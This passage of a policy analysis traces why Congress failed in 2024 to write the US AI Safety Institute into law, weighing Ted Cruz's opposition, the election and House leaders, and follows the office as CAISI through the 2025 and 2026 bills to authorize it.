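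In the table of contents, the titles of Division D run in order from one to seventeen, but the section numbers jump from 604 to 801 and from 1406 to 1601. Drafters most likely cut two titles late and renumbered the remaining titles but not their sections. Nobody appears to have said publicly what the two titles were. One could have been an AI measure, but the committee handles subjects as varied as fisheries and airlines, so the gaps are not evidence that the institute was ever in the draft.

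Several measures included in the bill resembled the institute bills. Title V would have given the Commerce Department a working group on supply chains, with an expiry date and a section headed "No additional funds." Title XVII would have reauthorized the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, another Commerce agency, with separate sections on its spectrum and international offices. Leaders were thus willing in December to give Commerce new duties, as long as they required no additional funds, and to legislate for particular offices inside the department.

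The package included three bills that Cantwell had backed. She had sponsored the supply-chain bill with Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, and had joined Cruz on the ticket bill and on another about household devices with hidden cameras. She and Cruz, the two senior members of the Commerce Committee, could evidently still make deals. The package also included an AI bill that Cruz had written, but not the one he opposed.

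Axios attributed the thin AI content to a lack of appetite for "big swings" before Republicans took over in Washington. That would better explain leaving out regulation of AI companies than leaving out a measure as small as S. 4178.

### December 18 to 21: the collapse and the final law

Elon Musk began attacking the bill soon after its release. He posted about it dozens of times on his platform X, calling it "one of the worst bills ever written" and saying that any member who voted for it deserved to lose their seat in two years. On December 18, Trump and Vice President-elect JD Vance issued a joint statement against the deal, Axios reported. They asked for a "streamlined spending bill" and an increase in the debt ceiling, the legal limit on federal borrowing. Johnson withdrew the bill the same day.

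Musk and Trump objected to the package as a whole. They cannot have caused the institute's exclusion, because the text they attacked already left it out. Some of the measures they blocked had wide support in both parties. Cruz's staff had announced that his three bills were "on track" to become law that week.

Chris MacKenzie of Americans for Responsible Innovation, one of the two groups that had organized the October letter, told Axios that there was "still an opportunity for inclusion" of measures from the withdrawn deal. His organization had been pushing for two of them, the TAKE IT DOWN Act and the investment limits. The remark is only modest evidence that the letter's organizers had stopped expecting a statute for the institute that year, because a reporter asking about the withdrawn bill had no reason to bring up a measure it never included.

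On Thursday, December 19, House Republicans produced a much shorter bill, H.R. 10515, which Trump endorsed. It suspended the debt ceiling for two years and dropped every technology measure in the December 17 deal, according to Axios. Tom Cole, the Oklahoma Republican who chaired the Appropriations Committee, brought it to the floor under suspension of the rules, as the Congressional Record's *Further Continuing Appropriations and Disaster Relief Supplemental Appropriations Act, 2025* shows. The bill needed two-thirds of the votes, but the House rejected it 174 to 235, with nearly all Democrats and 38 Republicans opposed.

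Cole tried again the next day with H.R. 10545, which left out the debt ceiling as well as the technology measures. The House passed it 366 to 34. The Senate approved it early on Saturday, December 21, shortly after the old stopgap expired, and Biden signed it that day.

| | December 17 bill | December 19 bill | Final law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number | H.R. 10445 | H.R. 10515 | H.R. 10545 |
| Government funding | To March 14, 2025 | To March 14, 2025 | To March 14, 2025 |
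| Debt ceiling | Unchanged | Suspended for two years | Unchanged |
| TAKE IT DOWN Act and investment limits | Included | Dropped | Dropped |
| Authorization of the institute | Not included | Not included | Not included |
| Outcome | Johnson withdrew it on December 18 | House rejected it on December 19 | Biden signed it on December 21 |

The final law did little for the institute's budget either. Axios had named NIST among the technology agencies hoping for more money in the full-year 2025 budgets. The stopgap postponed those budgets until March, when Republicans would control both chambers.

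### Cantwell's late filing

Also on December 18, Cantwell formally reported S. 4178 to the Senate, twenty weeks after her committee approved it. The Senate placed the bill on its legislative calendar as number 725 and recorded no further action on it.

After a Senate committee votes to approve a bill, the chair must still file it with the full Senate before it joins the calendar, the list of measures the majority leader can move to take up. The chair had not yet filed S. 4178 when the 66 organizations wrote to Schumer in October, so it was not eligible for an ordinary floor vote. Schumer could have introduced an identical bill and had it placed directly on the calendar, but he did not.

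Cantwell gave no public reason for the delay. Senate chairs often file approved bills in batches near the end of a Congress, and she may also have been waiting for the Congressional Budget Office, which sent the committee its cost figures on December 6. She filed the bill without a written report, which would have explained what each section was meant to do. Committees often skip the report, which saves staff time, but without one, Young and any future sponsors had no official account of how the committee understood the institute's duties.

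By December 18 the filing could no longer lead to a contested vote. The Senate votes on a motion to end debate two days after the leader files it. If Schumer had filed one on December 19, the vote would have come on December 21, as senators were leaving for the holidays. It would have decided only whether they could begin considering the bill.

The Senate could still have passed S. 4178 by unanimous consent, which it can do even while a committee holds a bill. There is no public record of anyone asking for consent, but someone may have tried, since sponsors often drop a request when they learn privately of an objection. With Cruz still opposed, Young and Cantwell had little reason to make a public request.

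House leaders could have brought up H.R. 9497 through an easier procedure, suspension of the rules. They used it for both of the shorter spending bills that week, and it is meant for bills like H.R. 9497, which the Science Committee had approved by voice vote. Cruz could not have blocked a vote in the House. On December 19 he publicly asked the House to take up the TAKE IT DOWN Act under suspension. The Senate had already passed that bill, so a single House vote would have sent it to Biden, but House leaders did not schedule one. Nobody appears to have made a similar public request for H.R. 9497. A House vote on that bill would have achieved less, because it would then have needed unanimous consent in the Senate.

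FGS Global, a communications and lobbying firm, wrote in its newsletter that week that S. 4178 and the CREATE AI Act were unlikely to get a vote before the session ended and that their sponsors would have to reintroduce them.

### Two House reports on AI

House members and staff also published two documents on AI that week, and they pointed in different directions.

On December 17, the bipartisan task force led by Obernolte and Lieu released its final report. Johnson and Jeffries had set up the 24-member group in February to advise Congress on AI, and its members had heard from more than 100 experts, officials and business leaders. The 253-page report contains findings and recommendations on subjects including health care, national security and copyright.

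Under the task force's plans for the government's own use of AI, according to Lawfare, the White House budget office would issue policies for federal agencies and NIST would continue to provide technical support. NIST was already doing this work under existing law, so the proposal did not depend on either institute bill passing.

The task force published its report, meant as a guide for later legislation, on the same day the leaders released a spending deal that left out the co-chairs' own bill, H.R. 9497. *December 2024 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Tolentino et al., 2025) reports that Obernolte confirmed the group had already met with Trump's transition team.

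People outside Congress read the report the same way. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, welcomed it and said the company looked forward to working with the next Congress and the Trump administration. Daniel Castro of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, whose Center for Data Innovation had signed both joint letters, called it an "actionable blueprint." Maya Wiley, who leads a coalition of civil-rights groups, praised its attempt at balance but said it had no "concrete measure to address potentially faulty AI." The AI Safety Institute was already carrying out one such measure, testing models before release.

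The day after the task force reported, Republican staff of the House Judiciary Committee and its subcommittee on the "weaponization" of the federal government published an interim report on AI and censorship. According to Lau and colleagues, it examined how far the executive branch had "coerced or colluded with" technology companies to censor lawful speech, this time through AI regulation. The staff warned of a "burgeoning federal chokehold on AI innovation" and treated the institute's work as part of it.

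The staff worried about informal pressure rather than direct orders. On this argument, officials suggest a change and a company that fears regulation or wants government contracts makes it, so the government suppresses speech without passing a law. The institute's agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic did give it a channel for suggestions, and NIST's guidance on disinformation and hate speech gave the staff a reasonable basis for asking where such advice might lead.

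The argument is weaker as a case against authorization. The institute already had these agreements and could keep making suggestions without a statute, so withholding authorization limited neither. A statute was the most direct way for Congress to narrow the institute's mission or bar it from advising companies on lawful speech. The House bill would also have removed some of the leverage the staff feared by banning the use of companies' information to regulate them.

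The staff report was not binding, members had not voted on it, and it came out too late to affect the spending deal. But it shows that some staff of a powerful House committee shared the complaint Cruz had made to the Justice Department in November, that AI safety work was a cover for controlling speech. The complaint continued after Lutnick renamed the institute in 2025. The Senate Commerce Committee, chaired by Cruz, recommended that Congress, before considering any new AI regulation, enact safeguards to keep federal AI programs, including the renamed institute, from curtailing speech.

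### January 3, 2025

S. 4178 and H.R. 9497 lapsed when the 118th Congress ended at noon on January 3, 2025. Neither had received a floor vote.

The TAKE IT DOWN Act lapsed on the same day, although it had passed the Senate. Its sponsors reintroduced it in the new Congress, and it became law on May 19, 2025, according to the U.S. Congress' *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025). Young and Cantwell also had to start again, with Cruz now chairing the committee. The next spending deadline, March 14, was ten weeks away.

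## Why the campaign failed: the explanations compared

Five explanations fit at least part of the record. A few Republican senators, above all Cruz, refused to let the institute's authorization into a must-pass bill. The election made waiting more attractive than compromising. House Republican leaders had opposed bills of this kind since June. The institute's name and origin tied it to Biden. The bills also came late, differed from each other, and had no deadline or popular following. Several of these can be true at once, so the useful test for each is whether the bills would have had a better chance without it.

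### Refusal by Cruz and a few colleagues

If Cruz decided the outcome, the institute should have been missing from every package that needed his agreement, both before and after the election. It was missing from the September amendments to the defense bill, the final defense bill and the December 17 spending deal. The last two included other Commerce Department measures that he had written or at least had not stopped. Congress did write an existing AI office, the NSA's AI Security Center, into law, but his committee had no say over that office.

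The most direct evidence is the December 12 Axios report, which counted Cruz among the Republican holdouts but did not name the others. Axios called S. 4178 and similar bills "broadly bipartisan and backed by industry," but Cruz saw them as an extension of Biden's approach to regulation.

Young replied that nobody had raised "a substantive objection" and offered to rename the body and edit the text. But he added that "something very close to" the bill he had written with Cantwell was "going to be needed." His offer did not extend to removing the institute altogether, which Cruz had asked the committee to do in July.

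Cruz accepted some federal role in AI standards. In the July remarks that the Senate Commerce Committee published, he called a bill by Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, and Marsha Blackburn "sensible" because it addressed China's influence over international standards bodies. The institute's supporters made much the same argument about standards, but Cruz objected to the people who would do the work. He told the committee that the institute would be "run by White House political officials and members of big tech," according to MeriTalk. His objection to White House officials would lose its force once Trump's appointees took over, but his objection to big tech would still apply.

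Cruz probably withheld consent for the institute during the defense-bill talks, but no published document shows this. It is a strong inference from the Axios report, his amendments and the custom that gives a committee's senior Republican a veto. The custom also explains how he could prevail even though his amendment to replace the whole bill had no cosponsors, since he did not need allies on the committee to refuse.

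### The election

If the election was the main cause, something must have changed in November, and Schumer said that it had. On election day, a source familiar with the negotiations told Axios that they were "going well." NACo, the counties' association, reported that the talks had fallen apart by the first week of December because key lawmakers preferred to continue under the new Congress and administration. None of these accounts shows that the leaders had agreed to include the institute, so they are better evidence about the AI package as a whole than about the institute itself.

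The timing suggests the election was not the original cause. Cruz had moved to strike the institute in July, and the September defense-bill amendments already left it out.

A general Republican wish to wait for Trump also fits poorly with what followed. A week after the election, an industry source told Axios to expect "a very unproductive lame-duck," with a short spending extension until Trump took office. Johnson instead agreed to the December 17 spending deal, which shows that Republican leaders were willing to settle many other matters with Democrats before then.

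The election probably mattered because it left Cruz with less to lose by refusing, since he could expect to write the next bill himself as chairman. This is inferred from his incentives, and he has not said publicly that he reasoned this way.

### House Republican leaders

On one view, Scalise's conditions in June would have stopped the institute whoever won in November. Johnson had also told Axios that he was very wary of "red tape" that might stifle AI development. House leaders never scheduled a vote on H.R. 9497.

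Other House Republicans still treated the matter as open. Obernolte still expected part of his bill to advance in December, and Axios had listed the Science Committee's September bills among the top contenders for the defense bill. Those bills would not have been contenders if leaders had been applying the June conditions strictly.

House leaders accepted new duties for the Commerce Department in the December spending deal, including on supply chains but not on AI. They may have been stricter about AI than about supply chains, or they may have been willing to accept a voluntary office that already existed. The Senate never sent them an institute bill, so they did not have to decide whether to accept one. Their opposition in principle is documented, but it is unknown whether they would have maintained it against a bill that Cruz had accepted.

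### The name and the link to Biden

The House bill had a Republican author and dropped the word "safety," but it got no further than the Senate bill. This is only weak evidence that the label wasn't the problem, because there is no sign that anyone offered Cruz the House text as a compromise. Young offered to change the name five days after negotiators had published the defense bill, and he was talking about a bill for 2025.

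Young had some support for thinking the label mattered. Dean Ball, an AI policy researcher at George Mason University's Mercatus Center, wrote in November that many Republicans were "turned off" by the AI safety movement because they saw it as "a progressive cultural cause" or as censorship by big technology companies. Basu (2024), in *Government AI Hub With Bipartisan Backers Braces for Trump*, also reported Ball's view that many Republicans liked NIST, and that a Republican administration would allow focused work on major AI risks that a Democratic one could not. If Ball was right, the same testing office could have won Republican votes under a different administration.

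Renaming the institute would not have answered some opponents' objections. Paul Winfree, a budget official in the first Trump White House, attacked the institute in a 2024 National Review article, *How the Biden-Harris Administration Created an Unlawful AI Regulatory Agency*. His main complaint was that Congress had never authorized it, yet he urged Congress not to authorize it. He distrusted the companies that supported the institute, and he distrusted its staff, particularly Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher who had put the chance of an AI takeover at 10 to 20 percent. He was wrong that the institute would regulate the industry, since neither bill gave it that power.

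The link to Biden made opposition easier to explain to other Republicans, but Cruz also objected to industry influence and cooperation with Europe. Those complaints would have applied whatever the body was called.

### Late bills with no deadline

A bill can also fail without an opponent. NACo counted more than 120 AI bills in the 118th Congress, and only a few advanced far enough to have a chance of reaching the president. The institute's supporters had to reconcile House and Senate texts, and the House committee approved its version less than two months before the election. The Senate text also included Cruz's section on race and sex, which gave some Democrats their own reason for doubt. IT Brew (2024) quoted one critic saying that a Cruz amendment "doesn't just destroy the bill."

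Lateness alone did not stop other measures. Cruz and Klobuchar introduced the TAKE IT DOWN Act (S. 4569) after the institute bill (S. 4178), and it still passed the Senate by December 4. Negotiators can also settle differences between two short texts quickly when the senior members on both sides want a result.

The lack of a deadline probably did more harm. The institute could continue operating in January without a statute, and members had little reason to fear that voters would notice if they let the bills lapse.

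Popular support helps a bill but does not guarantee that it passes. The Kids Online Safety Act, which would have required social media companies to protect minors, had the support of parents whose children had died after online harms. Axios (2024) reported that Musk backed it too. It passed the Senate 91 to 3 but died in the House. Issue One, an advocacy group on money in politics, blamed lobbying by technology companies. Such lobbying cannot explain why the institute bills failed, because some of the largest technology companies had endorsed them.

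### Two other AI bills as a test

The TAKE IT DOWN Act and the CREATE AI Act went through the Senate Commerce Committee on the same day as S. 4178, and both had bipartisan sponsors. Their outcomes differed, so they can be used for a rough comparison.

| | Institute bills | TAKE IT DOWN Act | CREATE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Put a testing office into law | Ban publishing intimate images without consent | Give researchers access to computing power |
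| Lead Senate sponsors | Cantwell and Young | Cruz and Klobuchar | Heinrich and Young |
| New federal body or program in law | Yes | No | Yes |
| Senate committee, July 31 | Approved by voice vote | Approved | Approved 19 to 7 |
| House Science Committee, September 11 | Approved | Not referred there | Approved |
| Senate floor | No vote | Passed December 4 by unanimous consent | No vote |
| December 17 spending deal | Left out | Included | Left out |

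The TAKE IT DOWN Act passed the Senate and was included in the spending deal, which rules out some simple explanations for the campaign's failure. Congress had time for an AI bill in December, and Republicans were willing to pass one with a Democratic cosponsor after the election. Johnson withdrew the deal, so the bill did not become law that month. But Crystal Tully, a lawyer at Wiley Rein quoted in *Tech, Broadband Bills Dropped by Congress in New Funding Bill* (Casper 2025), thought inclusion in the deal might signal a better chance in the next Congress for many of the dropped bills.

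Cruz's bill differed from S. 4178 in too many other ways for the comparison to show that his sponsorship made the difference. It created no office and had no connection to Biden's order, and victims could explain to senators why they needed it. In July, Cruz himself called it "a tailored solution to a real problem" and said that many of the other AI bills before the committee were not. The comparison is consistent with Cruz having a veto, but it is equally consistent with Congress preferring to punish a familiar kind of abuse over setting up a technical program.

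The CREATE AI Act is the closer match. It had industry and university support, its name did not include "safety," and its sponsors had more time because they introduced it in 2023. Biden's order had started a pilot version of the bill's research program, but Congress had ordered the planning for it before he took office. The bill still failed alongside the institute's, so a bipartisan AI bill could fail without a late start or the word "safety" in its name.

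Both bills included a federal program for AI research, which House leaders had ruled out in June. Cruz disliked the idea too, and in his July remarks he mocked the notion that "American AI can only be successful now with the government's help." Comparing the bills therefore cannot separate the effect of his objection from that of Scalise's. Cruz's opposition to the institute is also better documented than his opposition to the CREATE AI Act, since he tried to delete the institute by name.

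The rest of the committee session offers a little evidence. Not counting the TAKE IT DOWN Act, MeriTalk listed eight AI bills that the committee approved that day and described three of them as largely uncontroversial. Cruz's staff named none of the eight in their account of the Commerce Committee bills in the December 17 deal. Cruz or the House leaders may have objected to nearly all federal AI programs, including small ones. Or Schumer and Johnson may have bundled the AI bills together, so that the minor ones failed when the larger talks did. The TAKE IT DOWN Act did not depend on any such bundle because it had passed the Senate separately, which the institute's bill had not.

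### What 66 signatures could change

The October joint letter could reassure undecided leaders such as Johnson or McConnell that the companies the institute tested did not regard it as a threat. But the opposition that mattered came from Cruz, who already knew the companies wanted the institute and gave that as one of his reasons for opposing it.

More corporate signatures may even have strengthened Winfree's case. A week after the October letter, he treated it in National Review as proof of "classic regulatory capture." The coalition had grown since July mainly by adding businesses, which made that charge easier to repeat.

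No senator seems to have said publicly that the letter changed their mind. Rounds was the only Republican to cosponsor S. 4178 after the letter, and he spoke about efficiency, telling Basu that the institute "provides services for all entities of government."

Companies also lobbied on the legislation. Axios (2024) found S. 4178 and the CREATE AI Act in several lobbying disclosures for the third quarter of 2024, and reported that technology companies were lobbying on the defense and year-end spending bills. The younger AI companies were also adding staff in Washington. *AI Lobby Expands* reports that Anthropic had increased its outside lobbyists from three to five, hired an in-house lobbyist and expected to spend $500,000.

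The large companies' lobbying spending did not jump in the fourth quarter, as it might have if they had made the institute a priority for the lame-duck session. Axios put Meta's spending at $5.5 million, below its average of about $6.2 million in the earlier quarters. Microsoft's fell from $2.5 million to $2.3 million. OpenAI's rose from $430,000 to $510,000, a noticeable increase but a small sum. The figures don't rule out a serious private effort, since a few well-chosen meetings cost little, but they offer no evidence of one.

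Pressure from Texas might have influenced Cruz more than a national list. Hewlett Packard Enterprise, based near Houston, signed in October but does not appear to have pressed him in public. Companies also had reasons to hold back. They already had the voluntary arrangement they wanted, and Cruz was about to chair the committee that handles telecommunications, consumer privacy and online platforms. A company with business before that committee would have taken a large risk to support a $10 million office.

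### Weighing the causes

Cruz's refusal is the strongest explanation. It came before the election, it was enough by custom to keep the institute out of the defense bill, and it fits what negotiators accepted and rejected from his committee. His power over the spending deal was less formal, because party leaders controlled that text. They could have included the institute over his objection, but no leader had publicly made authorizing it a condition of the deal.

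The election is the next most important explanation, because it removed his main reason to compromise. The House leaders may have been an independent obstacle. There is good evidence that they would have resisted, in their June conditions, but also that they might have given way, in the later optimism of Obernolte and others. The name and the late start probably lowered the bills' chances, but the failure of the CREATE AI Act suggests that fixing both would not have been enough.

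Cruz could not have prevented a Senate vote if Schumer had been willing to use the floor time. Democrats and the independents who caucused with them held 51 seats. With its four Republican sponsors, S. 4178 could have started with 55 votes, five short of the 60 needed to end debate. Young and Rounds might have found five more Republicans, although nobody seems to have published a count. Schumer instead used the floor mainly for nominations. That was a reasonable choice, especially since the House might not have taken up the bill, but it left Cruz's objection in place.

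## 2025 and 2026: the institute without a statute, and new attempts to write one

In the autumn of 2024, Americans for Responsible Innovation argued that the AI Safety Institute would end if a new president repealed Biden's executive order. Donald Trump repealed the order when he took office on January 20, 2025, but the institute continued. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick gave it a new name and mission that June. In the summer of 2026, it was still part of NIST and still had no statute authorizing it.

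### The office under Trump

The Commerce Department did not move to close the office after the repeal, but its first months under Trump were difficult. Elizabeth Kelly, the institute's first director, left in early February 2025. Later that month, news outlets reported that NIST was preparing to dismiss about 500 probationary employees, who had little job protection. Much of the institute's staff was new, since the office was little more than a year old. Meyer reported at the time that AI safety advocates protested.

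A statute would not have prevented either problem. Congress can require an office to exist, but it cannot make a director stay, and probationary employees are as easy to dismiss from a statutory office as from any other. The Future of Life Institute argued in 2024 that staff who feared for their office would avoid long research projects, and that argument fits these months better.

Lutnick renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) on June 3, 2025. In his announcement he complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security," much as Cruz had in his November 2024 letter to the Justice Department. Axios' *Senators revive bipartisan AI innovation bill* (2026) described the change as a shift from AI safety toward rapid growth of the technology.

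Much of the institute's work continued under its new name. Lutnick made CAISI the industry's main point of contact for testing and joint research, close to the role Biden had given the institute in his October 2024 memorandum. Testing remained voluntary and covered cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks. CAISI also began assessing AI systems from rival countries, and in September 2025 it published an evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. That month NIST described CAISI's continuing work with OpenAI and Anthropic, the two companies that had signed agreements with the institute in August 2024. The new mission did not include the guidance on bias and disinformation that had angered Cruz.

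Congress let NIST spend up to $10 million on the center in fiscal 2026, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The ceiling was the same in fiscal 2024.

The Center for AI Policy's November 2024 warning came closest to predicting these events. Lutnick did change the institute's scope without asking Congress, but he kept the office.

A statute might not have stopped Lutnick. If Congress had passed S. 4178 in 2024, the law would have set the name "Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute," and Lutnick could not have formally changed it. But most of what CAISI does would have fit under the bill's voluntary mission. The bill mainly protected the institute against closure, which Lutnick did not attempt.

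Neither 2024 institute bill would have barred a president from giving new testing work to an agency other than the center. In June 2026 Trump signed an executive order on voluntary government reviews of new AI models. Bullock (2026) writes in *Congress Should Do Something*, an article for the Institute for Law and AI, that the order put the National Security Agency in charge of evaluating how well the models can carry out cyberattacks. The NSA had obvious expertise in the subject. Congress had also written the NSA's AI Security Center into law in December 2024, though nothing suggests that this influenced the choice.

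### December 2025: the block on state AI laws

Young said in December 2024 that he would reintroduce his bill in 2025, but he had not done so by the end of that year. The main AI measure proposed for 2025's must-pass bills was a block on state AI laws, which TechNet had put ahead of authorizing the institute in its October 2024 requests.

Republicans first tried to pass a moratorium on state AI laws in a large budget bill. They had shortened it from ten years to five by the time senators voted 99 to 1 to remove it, according to the law firm Fisher Phillips' *Congress Again Drops Bid to Block State AI Laws*. In November 2025 House Majority Leader Steve Scalise tried again with the defense bill for fiscal 2026. *Moratorium on state AI regulation reemerges* (Mitchell, 2025) reported on November 19 that the House and Senate were in final negotiations over that bill. Trump publicly backed the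 attempt. Scalise gave up in the first week of December, saying that the defense bill wasn't the "best place" for the measure, according to Transformer's *Another preemption defeat shows the AI industry is fighting a losing battle*. Trump announced that he would act by executive order instead.

Like the institute's authorization, the measure had been in neither the defense bill that the House passed nor the Senate's version, so the backers of each needed negotiators to add it in private at the end. MacKenzie objected to this in *Last-Minute AI Law Preemption May Sneak into the NDAA*, which he wrote for Americans for Responsible Innovation. That group had itself asked congressional leaders in 2024 to add a measure late in the session. But both institute bills had been through public committee votes, while MacKenzie noted that nobody had published the text of Scalise's proposal.

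The institute had wide backing and only one prominent opponent in the Senate. The president and the House majority leader supported the block on state laws, but MacKenzie's *AI Law Preemption Dropped from NDAA* lists state lawmakers of both parties, parents, faith leaders, unions and whistleblowers among its opponents. Cantwell, now the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, could also have refused her consent under the custom that had helped Cruz in 2024.

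The 2025 case weakens the idea that the institute failed in 2024 because no party leader made it a priority. Scalise made the block on state laws a priority and still could not get it into the bill. But overriding state laws was far more divisive than writing a $10 million office into law, so a determined leader might have succeeded with the smaller request.

Even routine renewals failed that December. MeriTalk reported that negotiators also left out renewals of a federal fund for modernizing government computer systems and of the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which protects companies from some legal claims when they share information about cyberattacks.

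The final defense law contained nearly two dozen AI provisions, according to *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026). Many pushed the Pentagon to adopt AI faster, and others required it to write standards and frameworks for its own use of AI. The law also created an AI Futures Steering Committee of senior Pentagon officials, whose tasks include setting the department's policy on evaluating AI. As in the previous year, Congress dealt with AI testing inside the Defense Department, and CAISI still had no statute.

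### February 2026: Young and Cantwell try again

Young and Cantwell reintroduced their bill as S. 3952 on February 26, 2026, more than fourteen months after Young's promise. Marsha Blackburn and John Hickenlooper joined them, so the bill had the same four original sponsors as in April 2024.

Young had offered in 2024 to call the bill "something else," but he kept its title, the Future of AI Innovation Act. The new version instead changes the AI Safety Institute's name to the Center for Artificial Intelligence Standards and Innovation, which Lutnick had already adopted. The press release *Young, Cantwell Reintroduce Future of AI Innovation Act* (Office of Senator Todd Young, 2026) presents the new version as reflecting Trump's AI Action Plan and the Commerce Department's "pro-innovation rebranding."

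The U.S. Senate's *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026* (2026) leaves the legal core almost unchanged from 2024. It keeps the 90-day deadline, the voluntary mission and the confidentiality rules, and its section on the center still grants no new enforcement power and sets no expiry date or funding amount.

The bill gives the center seventeen functions. Several involve testing, such as supporting red-teaming and measuring how reliable AI systems are. Others have little to do with testing, such as listing occupations that need AI training and examining how agencies might use AI to catch fraud. If Congress passed the bill without increasing the center's funding, CAISI would have to spread the same $10 million over all of them.

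The table of contents no longer lists two provisions from the 2024 version, the nonprofit foundation that would have supported NIST and the directive on race, sex and AI that Cruz won in committee. None of the sponsors appears to have explained either omission. Republicans had less use for the directive with Trump in office. The section on certifying and auditing outside fellows, which may also have come from Cruz, is still there.

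Some of the 2024 coalition also supported the new bill. SIIA, the software industry's trade association, endorsed it and again complained that NIST lacked resources, according to a list of supporters in *Future of AI Innovation* (Office of Senator Todd Young, 2026).

The Senate referred the bill to the Commerce Committee, which Cruz now chairs. The committee had not voted on it by July 2026, according to the bill-tracking site PolicySoup's *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026* (2026). Cruz does not appear to have said publicly whether he would accept the new version. Trump's appointees now run the office, but the companies Cruz distrusted still support it. The delay could be because he still objects or because he had other priorities. Even under Cantwell, who wrote the 2024 bill, the committee took more than three months to approve it.

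### June 2026: a draft that made the center a regulator

Jay Obernolte took a different route in the House. According to Bullock, he had spent months looking for a Democrat to support a bill overriding state AI laws, and eventually persuaded Lori Trahan of Massachusetts. Trahan wrote that Anthropic's April 2026 announcement of its Mythos model, which had unprecedented cyberattack abilities, had led her to support the bill.

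Obernolte also wanted to write CAISI into law. He had announced that plan at an earlier hearing, and MeriTalk traced it to recommendations by the House task force that he and Ted Lieu led in 2024. In April 2026 the two introduced the American Leadership in AI Act, which combined more than twenty bipartisan proposals, many based on the task force's report, according to Lieu's office (*Reps Lieu and Obernolte Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Advance American Leadership*, 2026). The bill's first title covers standards, testing and evaluation.

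On June 4 Obernolte and Trahan, joined by two more Democrats and two more Republicans, published a 269-page discussion draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. It combined existing programs, including CAISI and a pilot program that gives researchers computing power, with new safety duties for the largest AI developers. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that the draft would also override, for three years, state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models.

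Section 102 would do far more for CAISI than any earlier proposal. Bullock explains that it would authorize $100 million a year, ten times the current ceiling, and move the center out of NIST. CAISI would then become a regulator, writing rules for the transparency reports that large developers would have to publish and licensing the private auditors who check them.

Cruz had warned of this outcome in 2024, and that year's Senate and House bills had ruled it out, but the sponsor of the House bill now proposed it. By then the White House was also discussing stricter controls. Bullock reports that senior officials had even considered a licensing system for AI models like the one for new drugs.

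The rebranding probably made it easier for a Republican to propose this. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* wrongly described CAISI as Lutnick's creation, a mistake that shows how far the office had lost its association with Biden.

The draft split the coalition of October 2024. Brad Carson, whose organization had co-led the joint letter, called overriding state laws a "generational mistake," Roll Call reported. His group ran advertisements in Massachusetts urging Trahan to oppose the idea. Industry objected mainly to the audits and the data that developers would have to share, according to the Washington Examiner.

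Unlike the 2024 institute bills, the draft covered both binding rules and state laws, so each side found something in it to oppose. Bullock thinks most of the AI safety community would support or at least accept the draft if it overrode only the handful of state laws it replaced. He thinks the draft as written would affect state laws too broadly, and says Congress should not pass it. Because Lutnick has been skeptical of AI safety concerns, Bullock also doubts that the Commerce Department would make the new powers a priority, a problem that a statute could not fix.

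Bullock also noted that the draft's two main sponsors were fairly junior and did not appear to have the backing of their party leaders. A discussion draft is published for comment, and Congress cannot vote on it until a member introduces it as a bill.

### June 25, 2026: the House Science Committee approves a separate bill

On June 18, two weeks after publishing the draft, Obernolte introduced the AI Security and Innovation Act (H.R. 9363), a much smaller bill that dealt only with CAISI. His cosponsors included Brian Babin, the Texas Republican who chaired the House Science Committee, and Valerie Foushee, a North Carolina Democrat, according to the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026).

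The bill would rename CAISI the Center for AI Security and Innovation, which keeps the initials. It seems to be based on Obernolte's 2024 bill. The main section of its June 16 text still has the heading "Artificial intelligence advancement and reliability," after the title of the 2024 bill. The table compares the two bills as introduced or drafted.

| | 2024 House bill (H.R. 9497) | 2026 House bill (H.R. 9363) |
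|---|---|---|
| Name | Center for AI Advancement and Reliability | Center for AI Security and Innovation |
| Duty to establish it | Only if Congress provides money; no deadline | Within 60 days |
| Testing | Measure and benchmark AI over time | Test frontier models under voluntary agreements, including classified tests; test models from foreign adversaries |
| Role in government | Support agencies that manage AI risks | Join White House discussions of AI policy; advise the National Security Council directly |
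| Outside consortium | Yes | No |
| Company data | No agency may use it to regulate the company that supplied it | Similar ban, covering activities related to the data |
| Enforcement power | Nothing new | Nothing new |
| Special technical hires | Up to 15 | Up to 15 |
| Money | $10 million for fiscal 2025 | $20 million a year, fiscal 2027 to 2032 |
| Expiry | Six years | Five years |

The new bill's largest change is to testing, which the Future of Life Institute complained in November 2024 was described only indirectly in both institute bills. The new bill requires the center's director to set up voluntary agreements with developers and to evaluate whether their models could help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It also covers attacks on the models themselves, such as stealing them or bypassing their safeguards.

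Under the new bill, an administration could no longer avoid creating the center by leaving it without money, because the duty to establish it would not depend on appropriations. But the law would expire a year sooner. If Congress enacted the bill in December 2026, the center's authority would end in December 2031, with most of the last year of authorized spending still to come.

Other parts would disappoint the safety groups. The bill still bans using companies' information to regulate them, though in narrower wording. The Future of Life Institute had wanted the AI Safety Institute to decide for itself when talks with China were worthwhile. H.R. 9363 lets the center exchange staff and information with similar bodies abroad, but not with those in countries the law treats as foreign adversaries, including China.

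The commerce secretary could also study whether to move the center elsewhere in the department or make it a separate agency. The June 4 draft would have settled that question at once.

The Science Committee approved the bill 29 to 0 on June 25. The 2024 vote was a voice vote, so this was the first record of how many committee members supported a statute for the office. In his opening statement, Babin said the bill would support Trump's AI Action Plan by strengthening cybersecurity and keeping the United States ahead in AI.

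Most of the discussion was about money. In 2024 a Democrat, Haley Stevens, had objected that $10 million was too little. Now Obernolte, the Republican sponsor, called the $20 million in his own bill "insufficient" and offered an amendment to raise it to $100 million, then withdrew it, Roll Call reported. He admitted that nobody could yet say how much CAISI needed. Babin also favored a higher figure but did not want it to "undermine future progress on the bill." Obernolte withdrew a second amendment that would have removed the limit on special technical hires.

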